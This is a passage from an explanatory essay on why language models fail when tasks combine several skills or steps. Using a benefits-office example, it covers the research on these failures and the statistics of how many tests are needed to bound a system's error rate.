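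The office may save money by sending ten claims in one request, but a model that handles each claim well alone could do worse on the hard ones. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by putting fragile tasks in small groups and the others in large ones, which used about 43 per cent fewer tokens on average without lowering average accuracy. With Opus 5, the method used 24 per cent fewer tokens and accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

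It is less certain that models also shorten their reasoning within a single claim, where the five steps depend on one another. Li and colleagues combined only independent tasks of the same type. However, they cite other work in which models shortened their reasoning when a task was part of a conversation or a larger task, so the effect may well be wider.

### Skills that interfere with one another

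A model may also fail because the skills interfere with each other. Inside a model, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a high-dimensional space. The model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. This does little harm when only a few concepts are active at once. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that errors become more likely when a task needs two concepts whose directions are close, because the model has trouble telling them apart.

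They measured closeness with the cosine of the angle between two directions, ignoring its sign. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. For a task that activates a set *S* of features, the interference score is

CI = max over *i* of (1/|*S*|) Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)|,

where *a*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and the sum runs over all the other features *j*. In other words, it finds the feature that overlaps most with the rest. With two features, the score is simply half the cosine.

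Researchers can calculate this score without writing the combined question or testing the model on it, which would be very useful to an evaluator who has time to test only a few thousand of trillions of possible combinations. Lu and colleagues tried the score on two-fact questions like those of Khandelwal and Pavlick, keeping only questions whose parts the model could both answer. When they sorted the questions for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into bands by interference score, accuracy was much lower in the high-interference bands, with a correlation of −0.855.

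For individual questions the correlation was only −0.21, so the score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in whether a particular answer is right. An evaluator can use it to find the kinds of question that deserve more testing, but it isn't accurate enough for the office to predict whether a particular claim will go wrong.

The result also depends on a correction. Prompts of the same general type cluster together inside the model, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring any angles. Without this step, the correlation changed sign, to 0.178. They had good reason to do this, because the clusters differed in overall difficulty and the expected relationship appeared within them. But they identified the clusters by looking at plots, and another researcher might draw the boundaries differently.

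Lu and colleagues also trained small networks on SCAN, an invented command language, where they had the complete training data. In 11 of 13 settings, interference scores predicted failures better than counts of how often words appeared, alone or together. They did not test reasoning models, and their largest language model had 14 billion parameters. Calculating the score requires access to a model's internal activity, which the office would not have if it rented the model as an online service.

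*When Skills Fail to Compose* shows that skills can interfere severely with each other when nobody has trained them to work together. Each skill was a "soft prompt", a block of 20 learned inputs that makes an otherwise unchanged model do one thing. One skill moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits in pairs, turning that result into 66747328. Others edited the name or total in a record.

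When a single request required both skills, average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent. All 27 pairs of digit skills fell significantly short of the accuracy predicted by the product rule. When the model ran one skill, wrote down the result and then ran the other in a second request, accuracy was between 88.2 and 100 per cent. The second request gives the model both more computation and a written intermediate result, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helps. The harness is responsible for splitting work in this way.

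Training two skills together enabled the models to combine only those two. On two of the models, a skill reached median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 per cent when combined with the skills it had been trained alongside. Accuracy dropped to 12.7 and 0.5 per cent when the experimenters replaced each of those skills with a separately trained version that did the same operation and scored at least 90 per cent alone. After a simple repair had improved a pair, the repaired skill often no longer worked by itself, unless its training had also included practice on the original task.

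The experimenters altered the models' internal activity to look for a common cause of these failures, but did not find one. In the digit tasks, most wrong answers did not match the result of applying either skill alone, so the model usually had not just skipped one of the two instructions.

These results don't apply directly to the benefits office, because the models had at most 7 billion parameters and the office would probably give its model written instructions, not soft prompts. Written instructions worked much better in the largest model, coming within 10 points of the two-request result on 17 of 29 pairs of record edits. Ten pairs still interfered, including all six in which the order of the edits mattered. Order also matters in the office, because deducting an allowance before applying a percentage gives a different award from deducting it afterwards.

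### Finding the step that fails

An office that sees a wrong award usually has no access to the model's internals, but it can still find out where the work went wrong. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) does this by supplying the answers to a problem's early steps one at a time. In one example, a model has to work out what a woman earns from selling eggs by adding up the eggs she uses, subtracting that total from the number laid and multiplying the remainder by the price. The model fails on the original problem and still fails when the prompt includes the total used, but it succeeds when the prompt also gives the number left to sell. So the model can do the final multiplication but can't combine it with the subtraction.

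Supplying steps in this way separated three types of failure:

- The model can't do one of the steps reliably, even alone.
- It can do the individual skills but breaks down when several have to work together.
- It appears competent at every step in isolation but fails to apply what it can do in the context of the actual problem.

A model has trouble combining skills if it can identify a claimant's last day of work and can apply a transitional rule, but loses track when it has to do both. It has trouble with context if it can calculate the days between two dates when asked, but does not recognise that a claimant's letter calls for that calculation.

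Two models with almost the same score can need different remedies. On a set of problems about dates and times, one model from the Llama family scored 19.2 per cent and one from IBM's Granite family scored 18.2. The Llama model more often needed help with single skills such as reading dates, while the Granite model had trouble when it had to combine several skills. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters succeeded in 44 per cent of cases when given the answers to two related steps, compared with 22 per cent when given only the first.

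The experiment is weaker evidence that composition itself causes the failures. All six models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and many were poor at the individual skills. None scored above 23 per cent on calendar arithmetic alone. An and colleagues also did not compare their results with the product rule, and in some cases models did better than the rule predicts. For example, one group of 61 problems requires two unit conversions, two calculations with durations and an answer in a set format. The Qwen model averaged 70, 71 and 70 per cent on these skills, so the product rule predicts that it would solve about 17 per cent of the problems, but it solved 67 per cent without help.

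The averages came from the whole set of time problems, and these 61 may have been easier. Errors in the separate skills may also have fallen on the same problems, which raises the combined score, as it would with the smudged and difficult claims in the office. Either way, multiplying average scores for separate skills can badly underestimate a model. The office needs step scores measured on the same kind of claim for which it is trying to predict the model's performance.

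### Which explanations compete

Researchers use "composition" for several different arrangements, and an explanation that fits one may have no bearing on another.

| How the parts combine | Example from the benefits office | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One step needs the result of another, and the model answers at once | Choosing a rule that depends on a date the model must first work out | Unstable recall, an unused intermediate answer, unfamiliar combinations, interference between concepts |
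| Unrelated tasks share a prompt | Ten claims in one request | Less reasoning for each task |
| Separately trained skills run together | An add-on for reading payslips and another for reading letters | Skills that are incompatible with each other |
| Several dependent steps with written working | A complete claim | Weak steps, trouble combining steps, failure to apply a skill in context |

The explanations in the top row compete most directly because they concern the same kind of question, but they make different predictions. If unstable recall causes the gap, most of it should disappear when testers count only parts that a model gets right every time. If unfamiliarity is the cause, failures should be most common for rare combinations, however well the model does on each part. If interference is the cause, two equally rare combinations should differ in difficulty when one involves concepts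 that lie closer together inside the model.

Lu and colleagues' comparison with word counts on SCAN favours interference over the simplest version of the unfamiliarity account. But unfamiliarity could also cause interference. Training data shapes the directions a network uses to represent concepts, so a model that has seldom needed to use two concepts together may not have learned to keep their directions apart.

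On the present evidence, shorter reasoning is compatible with all of these explanations. Li and colleagues use it to explain failures on unrelated tasks in one prompt, and contrast it with the explanations that Press and Dziri gave for failures on dependent steps. Several of these problems could occur in a single benefits claim. For example, the model might have trouble passing a date from one step to the next, and make that problem worse by reasoning too briefly because the file is long.

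The office can test some of these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. It could first rerun each claim its model got wrong several times, unchanged, to see how many of the errors were unstable. If the claims had been in a batch, it could then run them one at a time. If errors remain, it could supply the correct date, then the correct rule, and note when the award comes out right. If an error disappears when the claim runs alone, the office should use smaller batches. If it disappears only when an officer supplies the date, the office should check the model's choice of that date.

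## Errors over long tasks, and the effect of the surrounding system

The product rule gives a model's chance of finishing a task of known length. Solving it for length gives the number of steps the model can take before an error becomes too likely.

For *n* independent steps of equal accuracy *p*, where a single error spoils the task, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. To find how many steps the model completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms. This gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

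*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this number the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 80% probability | With 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When a model's accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent, its score on a test of single steps rises by less than one percentage point, but it can complete ten times as many steps because it makes a tenth as many errors. The 50 per cent horizon is the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error. For small error rates, it is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Going from 80 to 90 per cent is a larger gain in accuracy, but it extends the horizon only from about three steps to between six and seven.

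The required success rate matters just as much. Whatever the accuracy per step, the 99 per cent horizon is about one sixty-ninth of the 50 per cent horizon. A model with an even chance of finishing a 693-step task can manage only ten steps if it has to succeed 99 times in 100. Suppose a claim at the benefits office involves 40 small operations, such as reading a date or adding a payslip to the total, and the office wants 99 per cent of awards to be right. The model needs to be 99.975 per cent accurate on each operation, which allows about one error in 4,000 operations. Showing that a model is this accurate takes a great many test cases.

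### When a model's own mistakes fill its context

The formula assumes that a model is as accurate on its hundredth step as on its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption by giving models a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

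All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would have had about an even chance of getting through 69. The models were also much better at either looking up numbers or adding them than at doing both together.

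The models' accuracy fell over successive turns. This could have happened because a longer transcript made the task harder regardless of its content, or because a model trained to predict likely text tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning.

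Length had little effect on larger models. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they did worse when the history contained errors. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve this problem.

The Qwen3 models that reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also suggest that the model starts each turn fresh because the software removes its earlier reasoning from the transcript. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation. The benefits office could therefore start a new conversation for every claim, so that a mistake on one person's file can't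 affect the next.

Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models did not get beyond six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the horizon formula, Gemini's result corresponds to about 99.8 per cent accuracy per step and GPT-5's to about 99.99 per cent, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly have detected.

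These models are from 2025, and newer ones should handle longer tasks. The task is also artificial, because a few lines of ordinary code would add the numbers without error. More can go wrong in real work, but a model may also have the chance to notice and correct its mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Horizons measured in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures horizons on more realistic work, in hours instead of steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the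 time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long the agent can work alone.

These horizons have grown very quickly. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The gains were weaker where success is a matter of judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

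A horizon of a week is of little use to the benefits office without a success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The 80 per cent horizon has since risen too, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts it at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026.

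Opus 4.5's horizon was nearly 11 times shorter at 80 per cent success than at 50 per cent, whereas the step formula predicts a factor of about three. The formula doesn't account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50 per cent horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office with work like this would gain more from finding out which claims the model always fails on than from knowing its average success rate.

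METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through Opus 4.5's two figures would give a 99 per cent horizon of about seven seconds. Although this isn't a measurement, it shows how little we can infer about high reliability from a 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent figure also depends partly on the shape of the curve. METR (2026) acknowledges that the curve has too few adjustable parameters to fit its two ends separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can appear to get worse at the 80 per cent level.

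The estimates are also imprecise. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under three hours to over twelve. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

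Horizons on companies' own work are much shorter. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam calculates that the 80 per cent horizon is about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes on Google's. His figure for OpenAI includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

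METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a year of the office's claims is a very large number of short tasks rather than one long task. A longer time horizon doesn't by itself show that the model gets 99 in 100 of those claims right.

### Harnesses that divide the work

In the results so far, the model works through a growing transcript. A harness can instead divide a long task into pieces and give each piece to a fresh call to the model. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies recursive harnesses, in which the model can call copies of itself.

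Suppose a claimant's file runs to 300 pages. The harness stores the file outside the prompt, and the model sees only the parts it retrieves. In the first call, the model writes a short program that splits the file into documents and sends each one to a new call with a question, such as which dates it contains. The program returns the answers to the first call, where the model uses them to choose the next step. The whole file may be longer than anything in the model's training data, but each call receives a short, ordinary request. Zhang and colleagues describe such calls as "locally in-distribution".

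A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was trained on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and the test texts had 2 to 4 million. With a recursive harness, scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short training tasks but improved much less on the long ones.

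Simpler harnesses let the model write code but not call copies of itself. They did well on tasks that code alone could solve but poorly on tasks that required interpreting every part of the input, as much of the work on a benefits claim does.

A harness can also lower a model's score. On a separate set of eight harder benchmarks, the older Qwen3 model averaged 22.6 points by itself and only 15.3 in the recursive harness. Qwen3.8, a stronger model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 30.5 by itself and 46.1 in the same harness, and further training raised its average in the harness to 58.5. For that training, Zhang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, study separate examples of each benchmark and design practice tasks with the same kind of solution, so the gain from training may not extend to unfamiliar kinds of work.

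In another experiment, they tested composition directly by taking 87 tasks that the trained model solved 97.5 per cent of the time and chaining them in random groups of four. The model had to solve each task before it could see the next. By the product rule, it should have finished about 90 per cent of the chains, even without the second try it was allowed at each task, but it finished 55.2 per cent. The 97.5 per cent may slightly overstate the model's reliability, because they had picked tasks it was good at, but the shortfall is large.

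By default, the model had worked through all four tasks in one transcript. After Zhang and colleagues trained it to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness, it finished 77.5 per cent. Merely suggesting this approach in the prompt lowered the rate to 47.2 per cent. So the office can't assume that a model will use a harness well just because the instructions describe it.

The work also has to be divided in the right places. If one call extracts "the end date" from a payslip before another call has chosen the rule, the first call has no basis for selecting the date the rule needs. A harness designed this way would have the same weakness as the office's separate tests. The calls that read the documents should return every date with a note of what it refers to, and a call that has the rule should then choose the date.

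### Checking the output

A check reduces the error rate without changing the model. If it catches 90 per cent of the errors at each step and somebody corrects them, accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent. A task can then run for about 693 steps, rather than 69, before the chance of an uncorrected error reaches 50 per cent. This holds only if the check covers every step.

The easiest step to check is usually the calculation, which an ordinary program can do perfectly. But if each of the five steps in the office's process is 98 per cent accurate, making the calculation perfect raises the share of correct claims only from 90.4 to 92.2 per cent, because the program can't correct a wrong date from an earlier step. Other simple checks can catch some of those earlier mistakes. For example, a program can reject a job that ends before it begins, or flag a final payment that falls after the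 recorded end of the job.

Mathematical proof is the most demanding kind of check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the software verification company Theorem. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the model Claude took existing tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, turned them into precise mathematical statements, and proved these for 239 entry points in 123 software libraries. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs. One of the bugs found appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input, the kind of fault that ordinary testing can miss for years.

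A proof checker rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks, so the reliability of the model that wrote it hardly matters. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that Claude's proofs cover only inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. A proof also covers only the stated property, such as not crashing, and a program that doesn't crash can still give the wrong answer.

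A proof also requires a written definition of correct behaviour, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*. The office could write one for its award calculator, because the regulations give a formula, and a proof could then cover every permitted combination of dates and amounts. There is no comparable definition of what a claimant meant by a handwritten note.

A second model can check work that can't be checked by proof, and it does much better when it knows what to look for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in which software broke a rule it should have followed. In code review, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them when it had to work out the rule from the code, and 20 when it was told the rule. Memory may have helped, since newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code, but memory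 can't easily explain why the model found more bugs when it was given the rule. The office should therefore give any reviewer, human or machine, a specific rule to check, by asking "Does the award run from the last day worked?" rather than "Is this letter correct?"

### When the reviewer misses the same errors

The share of claims that are still wrong after review is

P(model wrong) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the model is wrong).

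The second factor is easy to underestimate. Suppose the model gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong. The office plants obvious slips, such as swapped digits, in a batch of drafts and finds that officers miss 5 per cent of them, so the office expects two or three wrong letters per 1,000 to get through.

Now suppose that only 40 of the 50 errors are slips of this kind. In the other ten, the model mistakes the final payment for the end of the job because the employer's letter is misleading. The letter misleads officers too, and they miss eight of these ten errors. They also miss two of the 40 slips, so the office sends out ten wrong letters, about four times as many as it expected. Most of these ten concern claimants with the same unusual circumstances.

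The officer and the model can make the same error for several reasons. Some documents would mislead anyone. Both may be relying on the same outdated guidance. The draft can also lead the officer to the model's reading, because it presents one date with a fluent explanation and leaves out the other. OpenAI's researchers face a version of this problem. TechRadar reports that their agents' work often needs close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial correction.

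Adding more reviewers helps less if they all miss the same errors. When Sinha and colleagues ran a model several times and took the majority answer, it could complete only slightly longer tasks than in a single run, presumably because many of the errors recurred. A second model from another developer may be a better reviewer, since the models that Li and colleagues tested mostly had trouble with different tasks. Li and colleagues did not test reviewing, though, so the office would have to measure how often the two models miss the same errors on its own claims.

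The office could have officers decide a sample of claims before they see the model's draft. Where the officer and the model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a senior officer can find out which. The senior officer should also work through some of the claims on which they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. The errors the office plants to test its reviewers should include misleading dates as well as swapped digits.

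### Testing the whole system

The effect of the surrounding software is hard to predict. When METR moved its tests to different software, most scores changed little, though two of the five models it compared in detail had scored significantly higher with the old software. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the same harness raised one model's average by half and lowered another's by a third. Review can remove nearly all of a system's errors, but it can also leave the most harmful ones in place.

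The test should therefore cover the model together with its harness, tools and reviewers. For the benefits office, this means sending whole claims through the system as it will run, with scanned documents, the real award calculator, and officers who have their usual time for each file. The main result is the share of final letters that are wrong. Staff should also record the step at which each error began and whether a check caught it, because a low final error rate could depend on one careful officer and rise when that officer leaves.

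The office should keep the test claims and rerun them whenever it changes the model, how the harness divides a file, or how many drafts each officer reviews in a day.

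## What a finite number of tests can establish

Suppose the benefits office sends 300 randomly chosen claims through its whole system and every final letter is correct. The system may still get some claims wrong, because one that fails only occasionally will often handle 300 claims without a mistake. The office can calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be.

If the system fails on a share *p* of claims, the chance that *n* independent claims all come out right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

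*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* cases without a failure, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 claims without a failure support a rate below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1 per cent. The confidence level is 95 per cent because, if the true rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 claims in a row without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower than the limit.

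Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no serious accidents in new keyhole operations. None of the published series included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule, however, the results were compatible with a rate of such injuries as high as 4 in 1,000 operations for one series and 12 in 100 for another. Regulators also require drug companies to use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

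A single failure makes the test much longer. To support a failure rate below 1 per cent, the office needs 299 claims with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The number needed grows very quickly as the observed rate approaches the limit, as *CORE-RL* (2026) points out for software that controls simulated robots. If half a per cent of the test claims fail, the office needs about 1,200 claims to support a limit of 1 per cent. If 0.8 per cent fail, it needs about 7,000. Requiring 300 claims with no failures keeps the test short, but a system that fails on only half a per cent of claims would fail it 78 per cent of the time.

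Testing whole claims is more efficient than adding up limits for the separate steps. If each of the five steps passes 300 clean tests, each has a limit of 1 per cent, and the limits add up to 5 per cent for the whole claim, whereas 300 clean tests of whole claims give a limit of 1 per cent. The 5 per cent limit is needlessly pessimistic, because all five steps are very unlikely to be as bad as their limits allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three on these grounds, noting that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several limits.

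### What the rule assumes

The rule holds only if the office draws its test claims at random from the claims the system will handle, the results are independent, and somebody grades them correctly.

Random selection obviously fails if an officer picks 300 tidy files, or if next year's claims differ from last year's. It can also fail less obviously when the office uses a test to improve the system. Suppose the system gets some claims wrong, the office rewrites the instructions, and the new version passes the same 300 claims. The result is weak evidence about how it will handle other claims, because the office wrote the new instructions with those 300 in mind.

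Fresh claims solve that problem, but with repeated attempts a batch can still pass by chance. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent and none of the rewrites changes it, each fresh batch of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures. After five batches, the chance that at least one showed none is 22 per cent. The office should therefore report every batch, including the ones that failed.

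*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, after fixing the fault behind a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart from zero. If the failure came on the 50th claim, the office would need 423 more clean claims to reach 473, compared with 299 if it restarted. On this simple calculation, restarting requires more claims if the failure comes after the 174th, so a careful office would run whichever number is larger.

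Claims are not independent when failures come in clusters. For example, the office might process claims from one employer together, and the model might misread that employer's payslips every time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance that one failure is followed by another. Suppose the overall rate is 1 per cent and half of all failures are followed by another. The chance of 300 clean claims in a row is then about 22 per cent instead of 5, and the office would need about 590 clean claims to support the limit that 299 independent claims would support.

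Running each claim several times doesn't solve this. Ten runs of 300 claims give 3,000 results but cover only 300 sets of circumstances. Repetition shows how consistent the model is on those claims, but the office has to test more claims to learn how the model handles others.

If graders catch only a share *c* of the failures, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*cn*). In the earlier example, officers missed eight out of ten errors caused by a misleading letter from an employer. If the same officers grade the test and find no errors in 300 claims, the limit for errors of that kind is 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

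### Too many combinations

A failure rate of 1 per cent over all claims could mean that every kind of claim fails occasionally, or that one uncommon combination of skills fails every time. Ruling out the second possibility requires testing each combination separately. The table gives the number of tests needed for a job that draws on 20 skills, if each combination has its own failure-rate limit of 1 per cent.

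| Skills used together | Possible groups | Tests at 300 clean cases per group | Tests for 95% confidence in all the limits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 57,000 | about 156,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 342,000 | about 1.1 million |
| 4 | 4,845 | about 1.5 million | about 5.5 million |
| 5 | 15,504 | about 4.7 million | about 20 million |

The last column is larger because each separate limit can be wrong. If all 1,140 groups of three had a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent, about 56 of them would pass all 300 cases. Being 95 per cent confident that all the limits hold requires about 1,000 cases per group, with no failures.

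One test can count towards several groups, which reduces these totals. A claim that needs five skills contains ten groups of three, so a perfectly balanced design would reduce the 342,000 tests to about 34,000, which is still far more than the office could grade by hand.

Software engineers have an established way to cover combinations with few tests, called a covering array. This is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, appears at least once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a word processor with ten formatting options that can each be on or off. There are 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests are enough to include all eight on-off patterns for every group of three options. The office could do the same with ten yes-or-no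 facts about a claim, such as whether the claimant has a partner, is self-employed or moved during the month.

The method works well for ordinary software because most faults involve few settings. In one NASA database system, a single value triggered 67 per cent of the failures. Combinations of up to two values accounted for 93 per cent, and up to three for 98 per cent. In all the systems NIST studied, no failure required a combination of more than six values. Testing only pairs can miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults or more, according to Kuhn and colleagues. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cautions that larger arrays do not guarantee finding every defect either.

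A covering array doesn't put a limit on a failure rate. In ordinary software, a faulty line of code usually fails every time the program reaches it, so one test of the right combination exposes the fault, but a language model may handle a combination correctly nine times in ten. After a single passed test, the formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 95 per cent on the combination's failure rate, which is almost no information. The array also gives rare combinations far more weight than they have in real work, so the share of its tests that fail doesn't estimate the share of claims that will fail.

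It is also uncertain whether failures in neural networks involve as few factors as failures in ordinary software. *TestifAI* (2026) says the method relies on this being true, and that researchers have mainly used covering arrays to generate varied tests, without modelling how the factors interact.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what such tests miss in models that answer questions about photographs. They changed the image in five ways, such as blurring it, and the wording of the question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which gave 400 combinations of an image change and a wording change for every question. They looked at the questions a model answered correctly both in the original form and under each of the 40 changes alone.

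For two Qwen models, 26 and 29 per cent of these questions failed under at least one combination, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests failed. An evaluator who ran a random sample of combined tests would estimate a failure rate of about half a per cent, and would be unlikely to guess that more than a quarter of the questions failed under some combination. About 90 per cent of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran the tests again.

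With 25 combined tests for each question, covering arrays, which include every pair of changes, found 53 to 57 per cent of the vulnerable questions. Random choice found about 44 per cent. Trying the strongest changes first, on the simple guess that the model would struggle most with them, worked better than either and found 65 to 68 per cent. These percentages may be quite different for benefits work, because the models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and the tests combined kinds of damage to the input, not skills.

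### Average performance in many settings

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study how many tests an evaluator needs to establish a capability over a whole family of tasks. Sometimes the evaluator has to test every setting separately, and the paper identifies when fewer tests are enough.

In their first problem, the model will work in *m* environments, and the evaluator wants to estimate its average error rate in each to within ε. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to *m*/ε². The proof gives each environment a single input of its own and sets the model's error rate on each input independently, so results from one environment give no information about another. Finding only the worst environment's error rate is no easier, because any environment could be the worst.

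If the environments overlap, one test can provide information about several. Suppose the benefits office has 50 regional branches that all receive claims from employees and from self-employed people. The share from employees ranges from 20 per cent in some branches to 80 per cent in others, but claims of the same kind are alike everywhere. The office can build one test set with equal numbers of each kind and reweight the results for each branch. For a branch where 80 per cent of claims come from employees, each employee's claim gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each self-employed person's claim gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

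The cost of sharing a test set depends on how far the branches differ from it. Let *pᵢ*(*z*) be the share of claims of kind *z* in branch *i*, and *q*(*z*) their share in the test set. The chi-squared divergence between the two is

χ²(*pᵢ*, *q*) = Σ *pᵢ*(*z*)²/*q*(*z*) − 1.

The chi-squared radius, *V*, is the largest of these divergences over all the branches when the evaluator has chosen the test mix that makes it as small as possible. Wu and colleagues give a method whose number of tests grows in proportion to

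(1 + *V*) log(*m*/δ)/ε²,

where δ is the accepted chance that any of the *m* estimates misses its margin.

For the 50 branches, the even mix is the best choice and *V* is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 − 1, or 0.36, so the leading factor is 1.36. If no two branches shared any kind of claim, *V* would be *m* − 1 and the factor would be 50. The smaller factor depends entirely on the assumption that claims of the same kind are alike in every branch. The office would have to check this, because some branches might have a local employer with unusual payslips.

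Wu and colleagues proved that growth with the logarithm of the number of environments, *m*, is unavoidable for some families of environments, even when their radius is small. They also proved that the dependence on *V* is unavoidable if the test mix gives more than negligible weight to inputs that are much more common in one of the environments. Whether this holds without that condition is an open question.

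These guarantees do not depend on how the model works, but they cover only averages. A branch could have an average error rate of 1 per cent and still give the same small group of claimants a wrong award every time.

### Ruling out every failure

The paper's second problem is to establish how many of all possible inputs a model fails on. Wu and colleagues proved that black-box testing, in which the evaluator sees only the model's answers, cannot do this in general with any practical number of tests.

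Suppose each input is a string of *n* binary digits, so that there are 2^*n* inputs, which we can number in order. The evaluator may make *T* queries and has to estimate the number of failures to within *M*. The argument runs as follows:

1. Toss a coin. On heads, the model has no failures. On tails, it fails on a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs that starts at a random place.
2. As long as every answer is correct, the evaluator has no clue to where the block is. The chance that any of the *T* queries falls inside it is at most *T*(2*M* + 1)/2^*n*.
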